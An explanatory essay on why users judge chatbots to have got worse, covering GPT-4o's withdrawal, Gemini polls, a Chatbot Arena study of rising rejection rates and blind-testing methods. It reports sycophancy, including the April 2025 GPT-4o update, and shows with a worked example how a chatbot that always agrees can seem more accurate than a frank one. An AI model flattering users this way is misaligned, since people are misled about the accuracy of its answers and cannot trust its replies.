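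The average may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, humanlike design raised reported trust, while in Japan a version with humanlike presentation but little warmth lowered it. These comparisons were exploratory, with only about 100 people per group, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The conversations were also short and low-stakes, so a person who confides in the same chatbot for a year may react differently.

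The common belief that humanlike machines win trust may partly reflect how researchers study trust. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of trust and the uncanny valley, the discomfort that people may feel towards machines that look almost human. Most of the studies used still images or imagined situations and asked people how much they trusted what they saw. In a 2019 experiment by Kulms and Kopp, described in the review, people reported more trust in a more humanlike adviser but judged its advice on quality when deciding whether to follow it. Labels may matter even less than appearance. In *Understanding affective trust in AI*, calling ten applications "augmented intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" had no significant effect on affective trust.

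### Fluency and flattery as misleading cues

Users who can't check an answer have to judge it by surface features such as fluency. Fluency used to be a reasonable guide to the accuracy of a machine translation. Suppose that half of all translations were accurate, and that 90% of the accurate ones were fluent, compared with 30% of the inaccurate ones. A fluent translation then had a 75% chance of being accurate. If half of a new system's translations are also accurate, but 99% of the accurate ones and 98% of the inaccurate ones are fluent, that chance falls to just over 50%. A reader who still relies on the old rule will overestimate it by about 25 percentage points.

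*When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared people's judgements of translations with how much of the original text each translation kept. The researchers showed 306 people translations next to the originals. A language model had written one version to be easy to read, and the researchers had revised the other to be more faithful. For simple stories, participants rated the faithful version higher. For difficult literary and philosophical prose, they showed no reliable preference, even though the faithful version again kept more of the original. Participants' trust in the system's performance followed a similar pattern.

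Readers did not mark down the more fluent translation of the difficult texts for what it left out, though they did not rate it above the more faithful one either. Some may have noticed the omissions and accepted them in exchange for clearer prose, since the rating covered overall quality. Even so, a company that judged its translation system by such ratings would miss a loss of accuracy in the texts where readers most need help.

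Flattery can mislead users more directly, because it affects how they score each answer. Suppose a user's own opinion is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and the user counts an answer as correct when it matches that opinion. A chatbot that always agrees will be right 70 times but seem right 100 times. A frank chatbot that is right on the same 70 questions and half of the others will be right 85 times and seem right 85 times, so the user will prefer the less accurate chatbot. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 did well in its trial with users, which shows that flattery can win approval, though the trial did not measure how reliable the model seemed.

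### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In early August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed access to GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an optional "legacy" model. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February, and the protests resumed.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, sometimes as a friend or partner with its own name. About 13% described depending on it for work. One person who used it in a creative business called the sudden loss a huge blow. These users had learned the model's habits and built their methods around them, so a replacement could be worse for them even if it was more capable.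 Some also said GPT-5 was less creative and less reliable on complex professional tasks.

The third grievance Lai found was how OpenAI had made the change. Of the posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also mentioned users' rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no language about lost choice. Only 31 posts used the stronger words, and this correlation can't show what caused the anger.

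The 1,482 posts came from just 381 accounts that had chosen to use a protest hashtag, so they show what the protesters cared about but not how many ChatGPT users agreed. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined about 57,000 classifiable posts. The largest group, 30%, concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o and their view of how OpenAI had behaved. Others complained that the company had altered GPT-4o's behaviour through routing, system settings or safety measures while it was still available. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which collected Japanese and English comments just after the switch, also includes comments from both a user who cried all morning and one who said the new model contradicted itself.

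Many protesters said that newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this claim with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. They ran each script five times on GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, a smaller model in the GPT-5 family. A language model scored every reply from 1 to 10.

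| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

Empathy scores did not differ significantly between the models. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising danger, but more likely to give advice that it should have left to a professional. The result Keeman and Keeman consider most critical for safety came from a conversation with a 17-year-old who disclosed self-harm. Early in that conversation, GPT-4o's average score for recognising a crisis fell to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o's crisis scores also varied more than twice as much overall, so the model that many users found most dependable was the least consistent at recognising danger. A user in distress would struggle to notice this failure.

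Keeman and Keeman go too far in saying that users were wrong about what they had lost. Their scoring tool measures whether a reply recognises and validates feelings, and two replies can both do this but differ in humour, rhythm or warmth. Average scores were near 9 out of 10, which left little room to detect a difference. No clinician checked the scores, and the tool is a commercial product of the first author's company. Other researchers have found that apologetic wording can sway models used as judges of safety. The protesters of August 2025 were also comparing GPT-4o with the full GPT-5 inside ChatGPT, where memory and a different system prompt shape the replies.

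The paper suggests that people remember GPT-4o's best moments and forget its average ones. That might be true, but the study did not measure anybody's memories, and o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more than GPT-4o's.

### Whether a change of personality is a failure

A model can score higher on tests and still serve a particular user worse, because the tests don't measure what that user mostly needs. Suppose someone uses a chatbot for personal conversation 80% of the time and for factual questions the other 20%. The old model gives satisfactory replies in 95% of the conversations and 80% of the factual cases. For the new model, the figures are 70% and 95%. The new model is 15 points better on a test of facts, but this user's overall share of satisfactory replies has fallen from 92% to 75%.

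People who call an abrupt change in a chatbot's manner a reliability failure can point to the definition of reliability, which is whether a system performs as required. If people use a chatbot for company or support, its manner is part of what they require. An abrupt change also wastes what users have learned about a model, which is Hatherley's objection to updates in general. Fabes and colleagues add that a chatbot with memory adapts to its user, so the user is attached to something that their own conversations helped to shape. OpenAI itself treated personality as relevant when it withdrew the April 2025 update because of the model's personality.

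On the other hand, OpenAI never promised that ChatGPT would keep one personality, and a provider cannot test against a requirement that exists only in a user's mind. Users also want incompatible things, so any change of tone will disappoint somebody. If every disappointment counted as a failure, a provider could never correct a harmful trait that users liked. GPT-4o itself had not failed either, since it was working as before when OpenAI removed it in August 2025.

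The second view is right that dislike alone doesn't make a new model unreliable. But it is too narrow where a company offers a chatbot for emotional support or encourages users to build their work around it. A consistent manner is then part of the service, so an abrupt change is a failure of the service even if the new model is more accurate. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models and ways of carrying parts of a relationship over to a new one. These would reduce the disruption, but keeping GPT-4o available would also have left the users most likely to confide in it with a model that was weak at recognising a crisis.

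## Whether the model got worse or its users became harder to please

When a user says a chatbot has got worse, its answers may have declined or the user's standard may have risen, and the complaint alone isn't enough to tell which. Suppose a user scores answers out of ten and complains about any below 6. If the chatbot's answers usually score 7, the user will start complaining if they drop to 5, or if they stay at 7 but the user's minimum rises to 8.

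### What a readers' poll can show

In November 2026 the technology site Android Authority published the results of a poll about Gemini, Google's chatbot, in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026). Over 60% of more than 1,200 voters felt Gemini had got worse in recent months. Just under 20% said it had not, 14.6% were unsure and 5.6% didn't use it.

These voters chose to take part, and a large number of votes doesn't correct for that. Suppose only 30% of Gemini's users think it has got worse, but they are four times as likely to vote as everyone else. They would cast 12 votes for every 7 from the others, or 63% of the total.

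The way the site presented the poll probably encouraged complaints too. Walker (2026), in *Wait, is Google Gemini really getting 'dumber'?*, called Gemini's performance as a phone and car assistant "horrendous" and quoted several unhappy Reddit users before inviting readers to vote. Anyone who thought Gemini had improved could only choose "No, it hasn't". There is also no earlier poll to compare the result with, and 60% might have said the same a year before.

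The poll does show that more than 700 people were dissatisfied, and some of them had probably been using a weaker model. According to Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*, from 9 October users without a paid plan could use only Flash-Lite, the most basic of three kinds of Gemini model. Subscribers to AI Plus, the cheapest plan, were to lose access to Pro, the most capable kind. The poll opened five days after the restriction on free users began, so a free user who voted "worse" could be right about the service even if no Gemini model had changed.

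Others may have voted out of annoyance at Google's cuts. Just under 60% objected to the cuts in an earlier poll with more than 3,300 votes (Walker, 2026, *Survey shows Google's recent Gemini downgrade isn't going down well*). The cuts can't explain all the complaints, because some dated back to June. But the later poll didn't record which plan each voter had, so nobody can separate these groups.

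### A million votes on models that did not change

To tell whether a model got worse or its users became harder to please, researchers need people to judge the same unchanged model repeatedly without knowing which model it is. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) takes such judgements from the records of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

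The researchers analysed 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast from May 2023 to August 2024. Both models in each pair were fixed versions, either dated snapshots or models with downloadable weights.

Their account of a vote is a simple threshold model. Let qₐ and q_b be the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and r the lowest quality the voter will accept. The voter rejects both answers if

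max(qₐ, q_b) < r,

and otherwise prefers the better one. If the answers seem worth 6 and 7 out of 10, a voter with a threshold of 5 picks the second. If the threshold rises to 8, the same voter rejects both, although the second answer is still the better one.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Because this estimate compares each pair only with itself, new models joining the site can't explain the rise. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that received at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

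The direction of the change is more certain than its size. About two months was the most that voters typically had to compare a pair, and 92% of the votes came from 2024, so the long trend combines many short ones. Among the few pairs that voters judged for at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month. Across all 28 versions of the analysis, the rise ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month.

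Voters' preferences between the two models hardly moved in the same period. When voters picked one answer, they picked the stronger model's about two thirds of the time. In 2024 that share had no trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. Careless voting would have pushed the stronger model's share towards half. That share fell by up to nine points in the months after May 2023, when few people voted, so it was stable only from about December 2023. It could have stayed stable even if something, such as harder prompts, had made both models' answers worse at once.

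The average model on Arena became much better as newer models were added. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers in 20.6% of all comparisons in August 2024, slightly more than the 19.4% in May 2023.

### Why progress elsewhere can make a model seem worse

Chen and colleagues explain this with adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in 1964. According to the theory, people judge a thing against a reference level that combines their experiences of similar things. Better experiences raise the level, so something that hasn't changed seems worse. In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell called the result a hedonic treadmill, because satisfaction drifts back to where it started after things improve.

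In a simple version of the theory, the reference level is the average quality of everything a person has seen. Someone who has read ten answers of quality 5 has a reference level of 5, so a model that gives answers of quality 6 seems good. After they read ten answers of quality 8 from newer models, their level is 6.5 and the same model seems poor. A single answer of quality 8 would have raised the level only to about 5.3. Such a small change fits the Arena votes, in which people were no harsher just after seeing a strong model than at other times. The ranking can stay the same because voters see two answers side by side and can compare them directly.

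The theory also predicts that individual voters become harsher and that newcomers arrive with higher standards, having already used better AI elsewhere. Among 24,508 Arena voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the share rose by 2.30 points a month, though this figure comes from only 11,642 votes. Research on online reviews attributes falling ratings to enthusiasts buying a product first and later buyers liking it less, but that does not explain why individual voters became harsher. First-time voters were also harsher the later they arrived, by 1.25 points for each month.

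Both results depend on identifying voters by network address. A household or office may share one address, and one person may use several, so a "returning voter" who has become harsher could be a different person, and a "first-time voter" could be a regular whose address has changed.

The records also don't show which other AI systems people had used. The average quality of Arena's models rose almost in a straight line, so any other influence that grew steadily over those months, such as critical press coverage, would fit the votes about as well. Chen and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which people would use stronger or weaker AI and then rate the same saved answers.

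Standards don't always become harsher over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The second rating was 0.44 points higher on a ten-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. Individual ratings varied so much that one person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points to show a real change of opinion. One user's impression that a model got worse is therefore weak evidence that either the model or the user's standards changed.

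### Harder prompts, closer scrutiny and hidden changes

Arena's voters may have asked harder questions as they learned what AI could do. This is a serious possibility, because Seegmiller and Preum found that users' prompts moved further from the original mix over the months, and that models performed worse as this happened. But when Chen and colleagues adjusted for each prompt's language, length, number of turns and difficulty labels, the rise fell only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. On easy, single-turn English prompts, the rise was 1.30 points a month.

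However, the labels are crude and the records contain no prompt text, so questions could have become harder without the labels changing. The recorded features explained only about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair. By one standard calculation, all prompt features together would have to explain about 23% to remove the trend. That seems a lot, but nobody has measured how much they actually explain.

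Closer scrutiny is harder to rule out. A voter who has learned to check quotations will notice an invented one that they would once have missed, and will think less of the answer even if their threshold for approval hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues count both closer scrutiny and a higher threshold as becoming "pickier" because the change is in the judge. But the difference matters to a provider, because if voters are noticing more real mistakes, their verdicts have become more accurate and the old approval ratings were too generous. Asking people at different dates to rate answers with known flaws would separate the two.

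The faults at Anthropic showed that a service can change while the model's weights stay fixed, so providers might have served these models differently over time. The share rose by 1.41 points a month for OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots, 2.12 for models with downloadable weights and 1.16 for the eight models whose answers stayed about the same length. A stable length makes a new system prompt or output limit less likely, but it doesn't rule out a change in numerical precision. The site's developers also changed the voting page 56 times, which could have affected the results for every model, but the share still rose by 1.03 points a month between changes.

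Of 18 models with enough votes, 17 had a significant rise in "both are bad" votes. Separate faults at different companies would be unlikely to produce the same trend in so many models. For each model, the researchers estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that change from the model's own results. For example, if rejections of one model's pairs rise from 15% to 25% while rejections of the reference pairs rise by eight points, only two points of the increase are specific to that model. This adjustment reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

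This correction is useful for anyone who runs a rating system, whatever caused the drift. It doesn't prove that the judges changed, because it would also remove the effect of prompts becoming harder overall. Chen and colleagues infer rising standards by elimination, attributing to the judges whatever the alternatives they measured don't explain. At least some of the rise probably did come from the judges, since each adjustment changed it so little, but the exact share is unknown.

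The paper's title claims more than its data can support. The researchers deliberately left out 23 names that could refer to a changing model, including the kind of product that people usually complain about. Arena's voters were people who chose to compare AI models, and their votes end in August 2024, so the data can't show how fast standards have risen since then or whether people who use agents for hours at a time have reacted the same way.

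It can be fair for users to raise their standards. If a rival now writes a correct program in one attempt, a customer can reasonably be dissatisfied with a model that still needs three. The model is as reliable as before by the customer's original standard, but it may no longer meet the current one. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that rating platforms report both a score against a fixed standard and a score against current standards.

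### When complaining users were right

Some waves of complaints have followed real changes. Anthropic confirmed that faults had caused complaints about Claude in 2025 and 2026, and the 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions found large changes in behaviour. In 2026, Anthropic could not at first reproduce the problems through its own use or tests, so a provider's failure to find a fault is only limited evidence that none exists.

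Dated records are better evidence than memories. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching problems before editing code towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account did not confirm every claim in the audit, but it described closely matching symptoms. Higher user expectations could not have changed the order of actions in the logs, although a change in the tasks could have.

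Other cases are mixed. In October 2025 OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its coding agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found several smaller faults and changes in behaviour over time, but no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. Some of the changes in behaviour had been encouraged by new features such as compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the agent can continue. Users can also cause a decline, for example by adding untested instructions to their harness.

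### How much a wave of complaints should count

Bayes' rule shows how to weigh complaints when they can occur with or without a regression. Suppose that a model has a 5% chance of a real regression in any given month. A wave of complaints follows 90% of real regressions, but also occurs in 30% of months without one. Then

P(regression | complaints) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 0.045 / 0.33 ≈ 14%.

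Suppose that in 1,000 months a model has a regression in 50, and that waves of complaints occur in 45 of those months and in 285 of the other 950. A wave of complaints then raises the probability of a regression from 5% to about 14%, but about six out of seven waves are still false alarms.

The figures are invented, and the result depends most on how often users complain in months without a regression. If rising standards doubled that rate to 60%, the probability of a regression would fall to about 7%. If the rate were only 3%, the probability would be 61%. The number of posts matters less than it seems to, because complaints from people who have read one another's posts aren't independent. Specific symptoms are better evidence, because higher expectations might make an answer seem lazy but wouldn't explain Thai characters in the middle of an English sentence.

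A known change also raises the starting probability of a regression. If a provider has just changed the service in a way that has an even chance of making it worse, the same complaints raise that probability from 50% to 75%.

Even a 14% chance of a regression can justify an investigation. If an undetected regression would cost a company $100,000, the expected loss is about $14,000, so a $5,000 test that reliably finds the problem in time is worth running. If a less reliable test detects 80% of regressions and gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is no regression, a positive result would raise the probability of a regression from 14% to about 72%.

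### A blind comparison

A good test uses the same prompts and raters throughout and hides which version wrote each answer. A company can prepare by saving 100 of its own prompts with the model's answers, having staff mark each answer as acceptable or not, and recording the date. When complaints arrive, it runs the same prompts several times through the current service and through a pinned snapshot. The same staff then judge the current, pinned and saved answers in random order, without seeing version names or dates. They choose the better answer in each pair and separately mark each one as acceptable or not.

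| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Staff prefer the pinned and saved answers to the current ones | The service got worse |
| Staff have no preference, but accept fewer of the saved answers than before | Their standards rose |
| Staff prefer the older answers and also accept fewer of them than before | Both |
| Staff have no preference and accept as many saved answers as before | The cause lies outside the test, such as new kinds of request or long sessions |

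Suppose staff accepted 85% of the answers in March. In October they accept 75% of the same saved answers and 65% of those from the current service. The acceptance rate has fallen by 20 points, but ten of those points are due to the raters becoming stricter. Zhang and colleagues made the same kind of correction. Research ideas that an AI system had selected using earlier ratings appeared to improve, but the gain disappeared once the researchers allowed for how ratings of an unchanged idea had shifted.

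Repeated runs are necessary because, as with negative flips, some answers change from right to wrong by chance even when the model stays the same. About as many change from wrong to right, but frustrated users are more likely to post screenshots of the answers that became wrong.

The company should also decide in advance how many comparisons to make. With 100 comparisons and no real difference, one version or the other will win at least 60 about 6% of the time. Checking after every new result and stopping at the first alarming one makes a false alarm much more likely. When Li (2026) repeated a standard 5% test this way in *Who Drifted*, it gave false alarms in 75% of data streams where nothing had changed.

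Language models that judge other models' answers can change too. Li proposes having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-rated answers. Changes in the product can't affect those answers, so a shift in their scores suggests that the judge has changed. The method detected a change in the judge's version in all 60 trials and never misclassified it as a change in the product.

Pinned snapshots aren't always available, and one that runs through an API won't reproduce a fault in the provider's app. Users of a chat app may have only their saved answers as a fixed reference, and they need to test the current service in the same app and on the same plan. A free Gemini user who compared answers from before and after 9 October 2026 could show that the service had got worse, but not that Google had changed any of its models, because the user might have moved from one model to another.
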